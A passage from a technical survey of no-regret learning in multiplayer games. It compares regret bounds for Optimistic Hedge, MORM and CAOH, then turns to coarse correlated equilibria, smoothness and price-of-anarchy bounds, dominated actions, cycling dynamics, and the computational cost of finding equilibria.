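where u(a) is the action's adjusted payoff in the last round. With MORM's step size of η = 1/(32√n), the correction changes a weight by at most an eighth.

The weights are the derivatives of a potential, a single number that rises with the totals and limits how large any of them can be. In one round the potential grows by at most

η Σₐ w(a) · u(a) + (2/3)η² Σₐ w(a) · u(a)²,

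where u(a) is now the adjusted payoff in the current round. Suppose for a moment that the player could use these current values in the correction. A strategy's own adjusted payoff is always zero, so

Σₐ w(a) · (1 + 4η · u(a)) · u(a) = 0, and hence Σₐ w(a) · u(a) = −4η Σₐ w(a) · u(a)².

The first part of the growth is then −4η² Σₐ w(a) · u(a)², which is six times as large as the second part and has the opposite sign, so the potential falls. The player actually knows only the previous round's values, and the difference between the two rounds' values increases the potential. The proof has to show that the falls offset this increase.

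The potential is always positive, so MORM does not need lifting to handle a player with very negative regret. Soleymani and Piliouras designed the potential for this argument. Its initial value is below e · (2 + ln m), which makes the bound depend on the number of actions. The weights it gives poor actions shrink as a power of the accumulated losses rather than exponentially, so small probabilities change slowly in relative terms.

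MORM's bound grows only as √n because its proof measures movement differently. The earlier proofs bounded the change in a player's payoffs by adding up the other players' movements. Squaring this sum costs one factor of about n, and adding up the players' inequalities costs another. The squared Hellinger distance between two strategies x and x′ is, up to a constant factor,

Σₐ (√x(a) − √x′(a))².

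The squared change in any action's expected payoff is at most the sum of these distances over the other players, so the first factor of n disappears. For example, if a hundred opponents each raise the probability of one of their two actions from 0.50 to 0.51, adding up their movements gives a bound of 2 on the change in a payoff, twice the whole payoff range. Each opponent's squared Hellinger distance is about 0.0001, so the squared distances sum to about 0.01 and the Hellinger bound is about √0.01 = 0.1.

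The result is a regret of at most

96√n · (2 + ln m)

for every player and every T. The safeguard mentioned earlier, which lowers the step size if the potential exceeds the level guaranteed in self-play, adds at most 21√(T(2 + ln m)) to the regret against arbitrary payoffs.

### How plain Optimistic Hedge compares

These results left open whether the simplest optimistic rule already has constant regret. Ha proved in the same month that it does. For any number of players and actions, there is an η* such that regret is at most (ln m)/η plus a constant times η for every fixed step size η up to η*.

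In Ha's earlier proof, small high-order differences in a player's weighted payoff gaps added up to the log T over T rounds. The new proof instead uses an exact relation that expresses the differences of some fixed order as combinations of the lower-order ones multiplied by powers of η. This relation follows from a 1967 theorem of Jacques Frisch about analytic functions. The theorem guarantees that some finite order suffices but gives no way to find it, so the proof does not establish how small η* must be or how large the constant is.

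In November, Dagan and colleagues found that the answer depends on whether there are two players or more. In every two-player game, any step size up to c/m, for some constant c, keeps each player's regret below

ln m/η + η.

With η = c/m this is of order m ln m. The proof treats player 2's payoffs as fixed over a stretch of about m rounds. Player 2's probabilities are then ratios of exponentials, so player 1's payoffs are ratios of sums of at most m exponentials, which can't oscillate quickly. In reality player 2's payoffs change, but only when player 1 changes strategy, which happens only if player 1's payoffs differ between actions. Those differences lower player 1's regret, which offsets the error from treating player 2's payoffs as fixed.

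A third player breaks this loop, because players 2 and 3 can disturb each other without player 1 moving. For every large enough m and every step size below a fixed constant, Dagan and colleagues construct a three-player game in which one player's regret eventually reaches 2^Ω(m), which is at least exponential in m. Unless the step size is exponentially small, that player's regret grows in proportion to T. Even the step size c/m, which works for two players, leads to linear regret in some three-player games when m is large.

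In the construction, the third player is an observer whose payoffs depend on what player 1 does but who affects nobody. Suppose the advantage of the observer's action A over action B repeats every four rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of A over B | α | 0 | −α | 0 |
| Total advantage before the round | 0 | α | α | 0 |
| Total with the last round counted twice | 0 | 2α | α | −α |
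| Action the observer favours | Neither | A | A | B |

The observer has no preference when A is better and favours A when it is worse. It therefore loses about ηα²/4 per cycle, while playing either action throughout breaks even. Plain Hedge would lose just as much, since its total is also 0 in round 1 and α in round 3. In slower cycles, the prediction is right often enough to prevent such losses.

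Making the payoffs oscillate this fast is difficult because, with a small step size, two players can only produce an oscillation with a period of order 1/η or more. Dagan and colleagues therefore divide the actions of players 1 and 2 into blocks of eight and speed up the oscillation from block to block. The first block oscillates slowly by itself. Within a block, the probabilities of opposite actions rise and fall in turn, so adding them cancels the original oscillation and leaves a smaller one that is twice as fast. (Squaring a cosine has the same effect, since cos² θ = (1 + cos 2θ)/2.) The payoffs in the next block depend on this sum, so that block oscillates twice as fast.

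If the first block has a period of 1,024 rounds, for example, the ninth has a period of four, and the nine blocks use 72 actions. Each time the step size is halved, the construction needs about one more block, so m actions are enough to force high regret at any step size down to roughly 2^(−m/8). Below that, the player learns so slowly that regret reaches about (ln m)/η even if payoffs never change. Most of the proof shows that the cycle is exact and that players who start from uniform strategies settle into it. With more players, further pairs extend the chain of blocks, and the regret becomes 2^Ω(nm).

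This lower bound is consistent with Ha's theorem, but it implies that in some games η* is exponentially small and the constant is exponentially large. In those games, the logarithmic bound for Optimistic Hedge, with a step size tuned to T, is the better guarantee unless log T is also exponentially large. The linear growth of regret at a fixed step size is also very slow when η is small, because Ha's earlier bound limits it to order η · exp(−c/(√n · η)) per round. The lower bound also requires many actions, so it does not apply to a game with only ten.

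### Slowing down by soft regret

The exponential lower bound relies on a fixed step size. Ha and Luo (2026), in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, avoid it by letting the step size respond to the player's results. Their rule, CAOH, is Optimistic Hedge with the step size

1/√(β² + (S/Λ)²),

where β = 128√n, Λ = 16(1 + ln m) and S is the player's soft regret so far. Soft regret compares the player with the best fixed mixed strategy after charging that strategy a penalty for differing from the uniform one. It is never larger than ordinary regret, and it falls short of it by at most ln m divided by the current step size.

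A player who is far ahead has a very negative S and slows down, as under the earlier cautious rules, but here a formula gives the step size directly. The formula also solves the problem of negative regret. Multiplying S by the new step size gives a number that always lies between −Λ and Λ. An inequality of the RVU type holds for this number, and since it cannot fall below −Λ, the inequality limits how much the player moves in terms of their prediction errors. In self-play, the prediction errors are in turn at most a constant plus a small multiple of the players' movements. Together the two limits keep both quantities bounded for all T, and each player's regret is at most

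5120√n ln m.

For three players with ten actions each, the step size starts at about 1/222 and falls by a factor of √2 only when S reaches about 11,700 in either direction. Until then, CAOH behaves much like Optimistic Hedge with a fixed step size.

The algorithm fails if it uses ordinary regret, the more obvious choice, instead of soft regret. A player always gives bad actions some small probability, which adds to regret. If the added regret lowers the step size, these probabilities shrink more slowly and add still more regret. Ha and Luo prove that this version has linear regret in a two-player game with four actions each, whatever the value of β.

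Ha and Luo developed the rule in discussions with ChatGPT 6 Pro, which also wrote the first proof of the main bound. They had found an exponential lower bound for Optimistic Hedge in the same way, independently of Dagan and colleagues.

They also compared the two rules by simulation. Two of the players each want to choose a different action from the other, as in Chen and Peng's example for large step sizes. With a step size of 4, Optimistic Hedge makes them overshoot together in every round, so their regret keeps growing. The other players act as timers, who can each wait or choose a safe action. The harmful game continues until all the timers are likely to choose the safe action. Waiting lowers a timer's payoff only if all the other timers choose the safe action, so the delay grows exponentially with the number of timers. In a second set of games, the number of timers is fixed and the delay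 grows exponentially with the number of actions.

The largest regret under Optimistic Hedge levelled off at values that grew exponentially with the number of players or actions. Under CAOH it stayed far lower, whether CAOH started with the same step size or the much smaller one from the theorem. This confirms that adapting the step size can prevent such large regret. But a step size of 4 is far larger than those in the proofs for Optimistic Hedge, and the games were designed to exploit it. The simulation does not test the slow cascade that Dagan and colleagues describe or show how much regret either rule has in ordinary games.

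### What the constants mean in practice

All the rules in the table require full-information feedback with exact expected payoffs. If players see only sampled actions, the noise described earlier brings the worst-case rate back to 1/√T.

| Rule | Regret in self-play | What players must know in advance | Regret against arbitrary payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clairvoyant Multiplicative Weights | 12n ln m, on selected rounds only | n and T | No guarantee |
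| ECHO-OFTRL | C(n + 1)²¹ · (1 + ln(m + 1))⁴ | n and m | No guarantee |
| HOOD | 22.5(n + 1)³ · (16 + 4 ln m + ln² m) | n and m | Order √(T ln m), after switching rules |
| MORM | 96√n · (2 + ln m) | n and m | The self-play bound plus 21√(T(2 + ln m)), with a safeguard |
| CAOH | 5120√n ln m | n and m | 9√(T ln m), once T is at least 16,384 · n ln m |
| Optimistic Hedge, fixed step size | Order m ln m for two players, 2^Ω(nm) in some larger games | n and m | Needs a separate safeguard |

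CAOH is the only rule in the table that protects a player against arbitrary payoffs without monitoring or switching. Its regret bound against such payoffs is nearly 13 times Hedge's.

For three players with ten actions each, MORM's bound is about 715, so its error after T rounds is at most 715/T. Hedge's is at most 1.07/√T. The two are equal after about 445,000 rounds, when both guarantee an error of 0.0016, and only after that is MORM's the smaller. For other games the crossing comes after

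18,432 · n · (2 + ln m)² / ln m

rounds. This is never less than about 147,000 times the number of players, whatever the number of actions.

With three players and ten actions, the older T^(1/4) bound for Optimistic Hedge, which uses a step size tuned to T, guarantees an error of 8.9/T^(3/4). This is smaller than Hedge's guaranteed error after about 4,800 rounds, and smaller than MORM's until about 41 million rounds. The table shows how many rounds each proven bound requires.

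| Rule | Error 0.01 | Error 0.001 | Error 0.0001 | Error 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 11,500 | 1.2 million | 115 million | 11.5 billion |
| Optimistic Hedge, T^(1/4) bound | 8,600 | 185,000 | 4 million | 86 million |
| Clairvoyant Multiplicative Weights | 149,000 | 1.7 million | 21 million | 232 million |
| MORM | 72,000 | 715,000 | 7.2 million | 72 million |
| CAOH | 2 million | 20 million | 204 million | 2 billion |
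| HOOD | 4.4 million | 44 million | 439 million | 4.4 billion |

So a constant regret bound does not yet give the best guarantee for errors that anyone is likely to need. Someone who wants an error of one part in 100,000, or who doesn't know in advance how long play will last, has more reason to choose MORM.

These figures are upper bounds from the proofs, and actual regret can be much lower. The proof of CAOH's bound first gives 1792√n · (1 + ln m), then rounds this up to the simpler formula, which roughly doubles it in this example. If one of a player's ten actions always has a payoff of 1 and the rest have a payoff of 0, a CAOH player in a three-player game loses about 510 in total before settling on the good action, because the step size is small. The true worst case therefore lies between 510 and 20,420. Larger steps would reduce the loss in this simple game, but the theorem does not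 cover them.

### Other forms of play and the remaining gap

Constant regret bounds also exist for players who take turns. Ha reports a 2026 result by Tao and Zheng that, in two-player games with arbitrary payoffs, alternating regret is of order ln m and the CCE error is of order ln m/T. Abbadi and colleagues describe this bound as optimal.

Abbadi and colleagues also asked whether swap regret could stay bounded. In the same month, Tung Mai showed that it could, using another rule based on higher-order prediction. According to Dagan and colleagues, the rule's swap regret has a bound that is polynomial in the numbers of players and actions and does not depend on T. Average play then approaches the set of correlated equilibria, not just coarse ones, at a rate of 1/T.

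In Ha and Luo's comparison, MORM and CAOH have the best proven constants for external regret, both of order √n ln m. The argument at the start of this section shows only that the constant must be at least 1 − 1/m, which is below 1 for a game of any size. The exponential lower bound applies only to Optimistic Hedge with a fixed step size, so it does not close the gap between these two bounds for uncoupled rules in general. Ha and Luo leave open whether their own rule is optimal.

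## What the guarantee says about payoffs and behaviour

The bounds so far limit the CCE gap, but what a small gap implies for payoffs and behaviour depends on the game. In two-player zero-sum games, it implies that the players' average strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium. In many other games, it limits how low the total payoff can be, but players may still take actions that no sensible player would choose, and their strategies may never settle.

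### Two-player zero-sum games

The earlier argument about average strategies in these games works for any ε-CCE μ, whether or not it came from repeated play. Let u be player 1's payoff and c = u(μ). In place of the average strategies, take the marginal strategies x̄ and ȳ, which give each action the total probability that it has under μ. The CCE conditions are then

u(a, ȳ) ≤ c + ε for every action a, and u(x̄, b) ≥ c − ε for every action b.

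The second condition, player 2's, implies u(x̄, ȳ) ≥ c − ε, so player 1 can gain at most 2ε by leaving (x̄, ȳ). The same holds for player 2, so (x̄, ȳ) is a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. MacQueen (2023), in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium in Two-Player Zero-Sum*, proves the result in this form.

The factor of 2 is necessary. In matching pennies, player 1 earns 1 if the sides match and −1 otherwise. Suppose player 1 also has a third action that always earns 0.2, and a mediator makes the sides match 55% of the time, with heads and tails equally likely for each player. Player 1 expects 0.1 and could get 0.2 from the third action. Player 2 expects −0.1 and could get 0 from either side. Each can gain 0.1, so this is a 0.1-CCE. If the players toss independent fair coins instead, player 1 expects 0 and can gain 0.2 by switching to the third action.

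The conditions also approximately determine what the players earn. The best reply to ȳ earns player 1 at least the value of the game, and the best reply to x̄ holds player 1 to at most that value, so the payoff c is within ε of the value.

The proof fails for general payoffs at the step that uses player 2's condition to bound player 1's payoff from below. When the payoffs are not opposites, player 2's condition implies nothing about u₁(x̄, ȳ). In the game from Moulin and Vial, for example, each player gets 4 under the device but only 19/9, or about 2.11, when the actions are drawn independently from the marginals. Player 1 could then get 8/3 by playing A, so the marginals have a gap of 0.56, although the device's gap is −4/3.

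It is also not enough for payoffs to sum to zero among three players. We could add to Moulin and Vial's game a third player who has only one action and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. The game would then be zero-sum, but nothing would change for the first two players.

### Smooth games

For other games, Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, found a condition that limits how bad a CCE can be for the players as a group. Many of the examples involve costs, so let Cᵢ(s) be player i's cost in the pure profile s and C(s) the total cost. A game is (λ, κ)-smooth, with λ > 0 and κ < 1, if for all pure profiles s and s*

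Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ · C(s*) + κ · C(s).

(Roughgarden writes μ for κ.) The left side sums each player's cost when that player alone switches from s to their part of s*. If λ and κ are small, the other players' choices cannot do a switching player much harm.

Now let μ be a CCE and s* the profile with the lowest total cost. No player gains by always playing their part of s*, so

C(μ) = Σᵢ Cᵢ(μ) ≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, μ₋ᵢ) ≤ λ · C(s*) + κ · C(μ).

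The first inequality is the CCE condition, used once per player, and the second is smoothness, averaged over the draws from μ. Rearranging gives

C(μ) ≤ λ/(1 − κ) · C(s*).

With regret, the first inequality holds only up to an error. Measured in costs, player i's regret is what the player paid minus what the best fixed action would have cost, so player i's average cost exceeds that of always playing s*ᵢ by at most Regᵢ(T)/T. If C̄ is the average total cost over T rounds, the same two steps give

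C̄ ≤ λ/(1 − κ) · C(s*) + 1/(1 − κ) · Σᵢ Regᵢ(T)/T.

The loss term is the sum of the average regrets, so here one player's negative regret does offset another's positive regret.

Affine congestion games are the standard example. Each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and a resource with ℓ users costs each of them aℓ + b, where a and b are non-negative and can differ between resources. Suppose z players use a resource in s and y players use it in s*. A player who switches to it alone finds at most z + 1 users there, and y players make this switch, so the resource adds at most (a(z + 1) + b)y to the left side of the smoothness condition. For whole numbers,

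y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z²,

so this is at most 5/3 of what the resource costs its users in s* plus 1/3 of what it costs them in s. Adding up the resources shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, and λ/(1 − κ) = 5/2. Every CCE therefore costs the players at most two and a half times the optimum.

A game with three players reaches this limit. Player i has two resources, hᵢ and gᵢ, and each user of a resource incurs a cost equal to its number of users. Each player can use either their own two resources or three others: the h resources of both other players and the g resource of the next player. If everyone uses their own resources, each player's cost is 2. If everyone uses the others' resources, each h has two users and each g has one, so each player's cost is 5. A player who switched alone to their own resources would share h with two others and g with one, so their cost would still be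 5. This outcome is therefore a pure Nash equilibrium, with a total cost of 15 against an optimum of 6. So in affine congestion games, the worst-case ratio is the same for pure Nash equilibria and CCEs.

For two players with ten actions each and costs between 0 and 1, Syrgkanis and colleagues bound the sum of regrets under Optimistic Hedge by about 13. Multiplying this bound by 1/(1 − κ) = 3/2 and dividing by T gives a loss term of at most about 20/T. A 1/T rate for total cost was therefore available in 2015, long before anyone proved that each player's regret stays bounded.

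If the players have payoffs, the condition becomes

Σᵢ uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λ · W(s*) − κ · W(s),

where W is the total payoff, and every CCE achieves at least λ/(1 + κ) of the optimum. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* shows that this fraction is 1/2 for a class that includes firms choosing where to build facilities. For first-price auctions of single items, the constants in *Learning in Games* (2016) guarantee about 63% of the best possible welfare, counting the seller's revenue.

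### The price of total anarchy

The price of anarchy is the ratio of the total cost at the worst Nash equilibrium to the optimal total cost. In *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2007) defined the price of total anarchy by replacing the cost at the worst Nash equilibrium with the worst average total cost when players' average regret vanishes. This ratio is at least as large as the price of anarchy, because players at a Nash equilibrium have no regret. They proved that both are 2.5 for affine congestion games.

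The worst CCE can be much worse than the worst Nash equilibrium if society's objective is not the sum of the players' costs. Suppose 100 players each place one job on one of 100 identical machines, and a player's cost is the number of jobs on their machine. In each round, ten randomly chosen players share one random machine and the other 90 each have a machine to themselves. A player's expected cost is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. A player who always chose the same machine would share it with 0.99 other jobs on average, for an expected cost of 1.99. No player gains by switching to a fixed machine, so this is a CCE. The total cost is 1.9 times the optimum, within the limit of 2.5. But if society's objective is to minimise the load on the busiest machine, the result is ten times the optimum, because that machine has ten jobs instead of one. Blum and colleagues prove that the worst-case ratio for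 this objective grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of machines. The price of anarchy grows more slowly than the logarithm of that number.

Low regret can also protect an individual player's payoff. In another of their examples, souvenir sellers choose where to stand each day, and each tourist buys from the first stand they meet. If there are k sellers, a seller with vanishing regret gets at least 1/(2k − 2) of the sales in the long run, whatever the others do. With five sellers, that is an eighth of the sales, compared with a fair share of a fifth. Sellers who follow a Nash equilibrium have no such protection if another seller departs from it.

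### Equilibria that use dominated actions

An action is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more against everything the opponents might do. A player who understands the game has no reason to use such an action, yet a CCE can give it positive probability, as in Moulin and Vial's game. In the symmetric game below, each row shows a player's payoffs from one action against each of the opponent's actions.

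| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| **B** | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| **C** | 9 | 0 | 10 |

C always earns 1 less than A. Suppose a mediator draws (A, A), (B, B) or (C, C) with probability 1/3 each. Both players then always earn 10. Against this distribution, always playing A earns (10 + 1 + 11)/3 = 22/3, always playing B earns 4 and always playing C earns 19/3. The distribution is therefore a CCE with a gap of −8/3, and the players play C a third of the time.

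The share can be much larger. If the mediator draws (C, C) with probability 0.9 and (B, B) otherwise, always playing A earns 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10, which is what the players already get. So there is a CCE in which both players use a dominated action nine times out of ten. A player who switched to always playing A would gain 1 in each (C, C) round but lose 9 in each (B, B) round, and these balance because (C, C) is drawn nine times as often.

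Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, found games in which a CCE uses only dominated actions. In one such game, two players each earn 1 if they coordinate on A or on B. They can also use copies, A⁻ and B⁻, which work the same way but lower the user's payoff by 0.4. A mediator who draws (A⁻, A⁻) or (B⁻, B⁻) with equal probability gives each player 0.6, while a player who switches to a fixed action coordinates only half the time and earns at most 0.5. *Coarse correlated equilibrium is too lax*, a note, gives a similar game. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk conclude that knowing average play approaches the set of CCEs often provides very little information about what players will do.

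### Ruling them out

A correlated equilibrium (CE) never recommends a strictly dominated action, though a CCE can. In the game above, a player gains 1 each time they replace C with A. If players can gain no more than ε by swapping actions, C therefore has probability at most ε. Players who keep their swap regret low would rarely use C.

Low swap regret also protects learners from exploitation. According to Hartline, an opponent can manipulate some rules with low external regret to get more than the Stackelberg payoff, which is the most the opponent could get by committing to a strategy and letting the learner best-respond. Rules with low swap regret prevent this, but the usual bounds on swap regret are larger than those on external regret. A CE can also still lead to bad outcomes. At the crossing, the distribution that gives (Go, Go), (Go, Stop) and (Stop, Go) probability 1/3 each is a CE,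 although the drivers crash a third of the time.

Common learning rules also avoid dominated actions, even though they are not designed to reach a CE. Under Hedge, A's past total in the example grows by 1 more than C's in every round, so the ratio of C's probability to A's in round t is exp(−η(t − 1)). With η = 0.01, the expected number of rounds in which a player uses C is at most about 70, however long the game lasts and whatever the opponent does.

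Viossat and Zapechelnyuk study regret matching and related rules, which play only actions with positive regret as long as there are any. Once a player's largest average regret is below 1, the player stops using C, because if C had positive regret, A's regret would exceed 1. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk also prove that in two-player games, if repeatedly deleting strictly dominated actions leaves a single profile, the average strategies approach it.

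These arguments use details of the rules, so they do not help someone who knows only that regret is low. By the converse theorem, some rules with vanishing regret lead to the CCE that plays C nine times out of ten.

Smoothness bounds apply to every CCE, including the absurd ones. With (A, A) as the optimal profile, the example satisfies the smoothness condition with λ = 0.6 and κ = 0.5, which guarantees the players at least 40% of the optimal total payoff of 20. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023) describes how to use a linear program to find the best such constants for any game. But the bound limits only the total payoff, and the CCE that relies on C gives each player 10, which adds up to the optimal total of 20, so no welfare bound could exclude it.

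In some games smoothness provides no useful bound. Roughgarden's example is a game in which players build a network by choosing their own links. Everyone's cost is infinite if the network is disconnected, and combining one player's links from a good network with the other players' links from another may produce a disconnected network, so no finite λ and κ satisfy the smoothness condition. *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (2012) defines a weaker form of smoothness under which the welfare bound still holds for every CE, but welfare in a CCE can be much lower.

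### Settled averages and restless players

Even when average play approaches a Nash equilibrium, the players themselves may not. Matching pennies shows why. Let p and q be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 choose heads, and let both use Hedge with steps so small that their strategies move continuously. Player 1 wants to match, so heads beats tails for player 1 by 2(2q − 1), and the logarithm of p/(1 − p) rises at a rate proportional to this. For player 2, the logarithm of q/(1 − q) rises in proportion to −2(2p − 1). The logarithm of p(1 − p) changes at 1 − 2p times the first rate, and that of q(1 − q) at 1 − 2q times the second. These two changes cancel, so

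p(1 − p) · q(1 − q)

stays constant. If the players start at p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the product is 0.04 forever. At the equilibrium it would be 0.0625, so they never get there. They circle it instead, and each probability swings between 0.2 and 0.8.

Their average probabilities over each circuit still equal the equilibrium probabilities exactly. After each circuit, p/(1 − p) returns to its starting value, so 2q − 1 must average 0 and q must average 1/2. By the same argument, p averages 1/2. With steps of a fixed size, the players move in straight lines when plotted by the logarithms of p/(1 − p) and q/(1 − q). Each step takes them outside the closed curve they were on, so they spiral away from the equilibrium.

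Hedge belongs to a family called follow the regularised leader, or FTRL. In each round, an FTRL player picks the mixed strategy that maximises the total payoff it would have earned in past rounds, minus a penalty that keeps the player from jumping to the current best action. Hedge's penalty is based on entropy, and other penalties give other rules in the family. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) extended the circling result to the whole family in two-player zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium.

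Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) proved in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* that only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable under continuous-time FTRL, in games with any number of players and arbitrary payoffs. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if players who start close enough to it stay close and converge to it, and strict if every player has a unique best reply. Strict equilibria are always pure, so no mixed equilibrium is asymptotically stable under these dynamics.

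The proof tracks the players' past payoff totals, one for each action, rather than their strategies. How fast a player's totals grow depends on what the others do, but not on the player's own totals. By Liouville's formula, a set of possible totals therefore keeps its volume as it moves, whatever the game. A fully mixed equilibrium cannot attract all nearby starting points, because the set would then have to shrink to a point (ignoring shifts that add the same amount to all of a player's totals). If the equilibrium mixes only some of the actions, Flokas and colleagues apply the argument to the smaller game with only those actions. The argument does not rule out convergence to a pure equilibrium, where the best action's lead grows without limit. The set can then move off to infinity without losing volume while the strategies converge.

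*Survival of the strictest* (2021) shows that the same division holds for players with partial information. Strict equilibria are stable and attract nearby play with high probability, but mixed equilibria do not. These results do not cover optimistic rules. The dichotomy for optimistic mirror descent described earlier implies that the players in a two-player zero-sum game come within ε of a Nash equilibrium in some round, because their regrets cannot both be negative in such a game.

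Averages need not converge to a single point either. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that, under their rules, the average strategies in a three-action game of Lloyd Shapley's approach either the Nash equilibrium or a hexagon around it. Average play approaches the set of CCEs in both cases, but when the average strategies approach the hexagon, it keeps moving through that set, more and more slowly.

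Even where the current strategies do reach an equilibrium, they can take far longer than average play does. Anagnostides and colleagues construct two-player potential games in which the average play of regret matching is an ε-CCE after order 1/ε² rounds, but its current strategies need a number of rounds exponential in 1/ε to come within ε of a Nash equilibrium. Each improvement requires an action whose regret has become very negative. Regret matching does not play that action until its regret is positive again, and each wait is longer than the last. Regret matching⁺, which resets negative regret totals to zero, needs only order 1/ε⁴ rounds.

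Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010) showed that when each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, low regret brings the flow close to equilibrium on most days. Monnot and Piliouras gave a shorter argument that also covers players who are small but not negligible. If the load on a road varies, its users are more likely to be there when it is crowded. A driver who used each road just as often, but chose independently of the other drivers, would avoid this extra delay. In a CCE nobody can gain that way, so the loads can hardly vary. But the bound is weak. If each player controls a share δ of the traffic, the fraction of players who may still want to switch is of order δ^(1/8), which is about 0.18 even for a million players.

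### Best and worst equilibria in sampled games

Worst-case ratios over a class of games do not show how far apart CCEs and Nash equilibria are in a typical game. Monnot and Piliouras measured the gap in millions of random games with costs. The value of learning is the total cost of the best Nash equilibrium divided by that of the best CCE. The price of learning is the total cost of the worst CCE divided by that of the worst Nash equilibrium. Both ratios are at least 1. Here are the totals for the crossing, taking each driver's cost as 1 minus their payoff.

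| Equilibrium at the crossing | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Best CCE (Aumann's device) | 0.667 |
| Best Nash (one driver always goes) | 0.75 |
| Worst Nash (independent coins) | 1 |
| Worst CCE (a crash a third of the time) | 1.167 |

The value of learning is 0.75/0.667 = 1.125 and the price of learning is 1.167.

In games with two players and two actions each, the price of learning can approach but not exceed 2. The value of learning can come arbitrarily close to 3/2, and Monnot and Piliouras conjecture that it cannot go higher. In ten million sampled games, a value of 1 was by far the most common, higher values were increasingly rare, and only a few came near 1.4.

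The ratio is usually 1, largely because few random games of this size have more than one equilibrium of any kind. Each player has a dominant action with probability 1/2, so at least one player has one in three quarters of the games. The other player then has a single best reply, which leaves only one CCE. Another eighth of the games resemble matching pennies, and the four CE inequalities again have a single solution. Only the last eighth, games with two pure Nash equilibria like the crossing, can have a ratio above 1.

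Both ratios are unbounded once one player has a third action. In one example, the best Nash equilibrium has a total cost of about 1/3, while a CCE can bring the total arbitrarily close to 0. The ratio grows without bound because its denominator approaches 0, although the players save only about a sixth of the largest possible total cost. Adding 1 to every cost would leave the players' incentives unchanged but reduce the ratio to about 1.17.

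In a million sampled games with three actions per player, most ratios were still small, but the largest were in the tens. The two ratios were strongly negatively correlated, and no sampled game had high values of both. When the best CCE was much better than the best Nash equilibrium, the worst CCE was usually only a little worse than the worst Nash equilibrium. Monnot and Piliouras kept to small games because finding the best CCE of a large game is computationally hard.

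## The cost of computing an equilibrium, and of finding a good one

If a game's payoff table is small enough to store, a linear program finds its best CCE. Let W(s) be the total payoff in the pure profile s. The program chooses the probabilities μ(s) to

maximise Σₛ μ(s) · W(s)

subject to

Σₛ μ(s) · [uᵢ(a′, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)] ≤ 0 for every player i and every action a′ of that player,

Σₛ μ(s) = 1, and μ(s) ≥ 0 for every s.

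Any other weighted sum of the probabilities can replace the total payoff, and without an objective the program finds some CCE. Standard algorithms solve the program in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows at most as a power of the size of the payoff table. But the table grows exponentially with the number of players. With 10 players and 5 actions each, the program has 50 incentive constraints and 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 variables. An eleventh player with 5 actions would add 5 constraints and multiply the number of variables by 5.

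### Fifty-one profiles are enough

Since there are so few constraints, some CCE gives positive probability to at most nm + 1 profiles. Suppose a CCE uses K > nm + 1 profiles. Shifting probability among them without changing the total probability or any of the nm expected gains from fixed actions means satisfying nm + 1 linear equations in K unknowns, so a nonzero solution exists. We shift probability in that direction, or in the opposite direction if the first would lower the total payoff, until some profile's probability reaches zero. The result is still a CCE and uses fewer profiles. Repeating this leaves at most nm + 1 profiles, or 51 of the 9,765,625 in the example.

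*Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application* (Babichenko, Barman and Peretz, 2013) gets a bound of order nm from an argument that Germano and Lugosi had used for correlated equilibria.

The same argument can shorten a record of play. If we assign probabilities to the T rounds, we can discard all but nm + 1 of them and reweight the rest without changing the CCE gap. Two Hedge players with ten actions each must play up to 11,513 rounds to reach an error of 0.01, but afterwards 21 of those rounds, suitably weighted, are enough to describe an equilibrium with the same error.

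### What a round of learning costs

In the game with 10 players and 5 actions, Hedge guarantees an error of 0.01 after 8,048 rounds. Each round requires the expected payoffs of all 50 actions. Computing them from the payoff table uses each of its 97,656,250 entries once, so the whole run processes nearly 800 billion entries.

Sampling takes much less computation. In each round, every player draws an action, and we look up what each of the 50 actions would have earned against the others' draws. About 76,000 rounds give an approximate equilibrium with an error of 0.01, with 99% confidence, by the earlier bound for players who see each other's drawn actions. That takes 3.8 million lookups, about 4% of the table.

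In general, this approach needs on the order of nm/ε² payoffs, up to logarithmic factors. *Near-Optimal Quantum Algorithms for Computing (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria of General-Sum Games* (Li, Wang and Zhang, 2025) reduces the dependence on m by using a quantum computer that can query many profiles in superposition. Its algorithm makes on the order of n√m/ε^2.5 queries, and the paper proves that any quantum algorithm needs at least on the order of n√m queries when ε is small.

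If we ignore constants and logarithms, the quantum algorithm makes fewer queries than the classical method only when each player has more than 1/ε actions, which is 100 actions for an error of 0.01. If we also count the operations needed to read its memory, its running time for n players with m actions each is of order n²√m/ε^4.5. With two players and an error of 0.1, it would beat the classical method only if each player had more than about 400,000 actions. Faster learning rules might improve the dependence on ε, but Li and colleagues explain that sampling noise disrupts the smoothness that the proofs for Optimistic Hedge rely on.

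Learning is less suitable for very high accuracy, because even with a 1/T rate, each further decimal place takes ten times as many rounds. Linear programming algorithms can solve the problem exactly, and the work they need for an approximate solution grows only polynomially in the number of decimal places.

### Games with a short description

The payoff table of a game with a hundred players is too large to write down, but many such games have a structure that allows a short description. Even with 10 players and 5 actions each, the table must list 10 × 5^10 payoffs, or about 98 million.

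| Type of game | What a player's payoff depends on | Payoffs to list |
|---|---|---|
| No special structure | Everyone's action | 97,656,250 |
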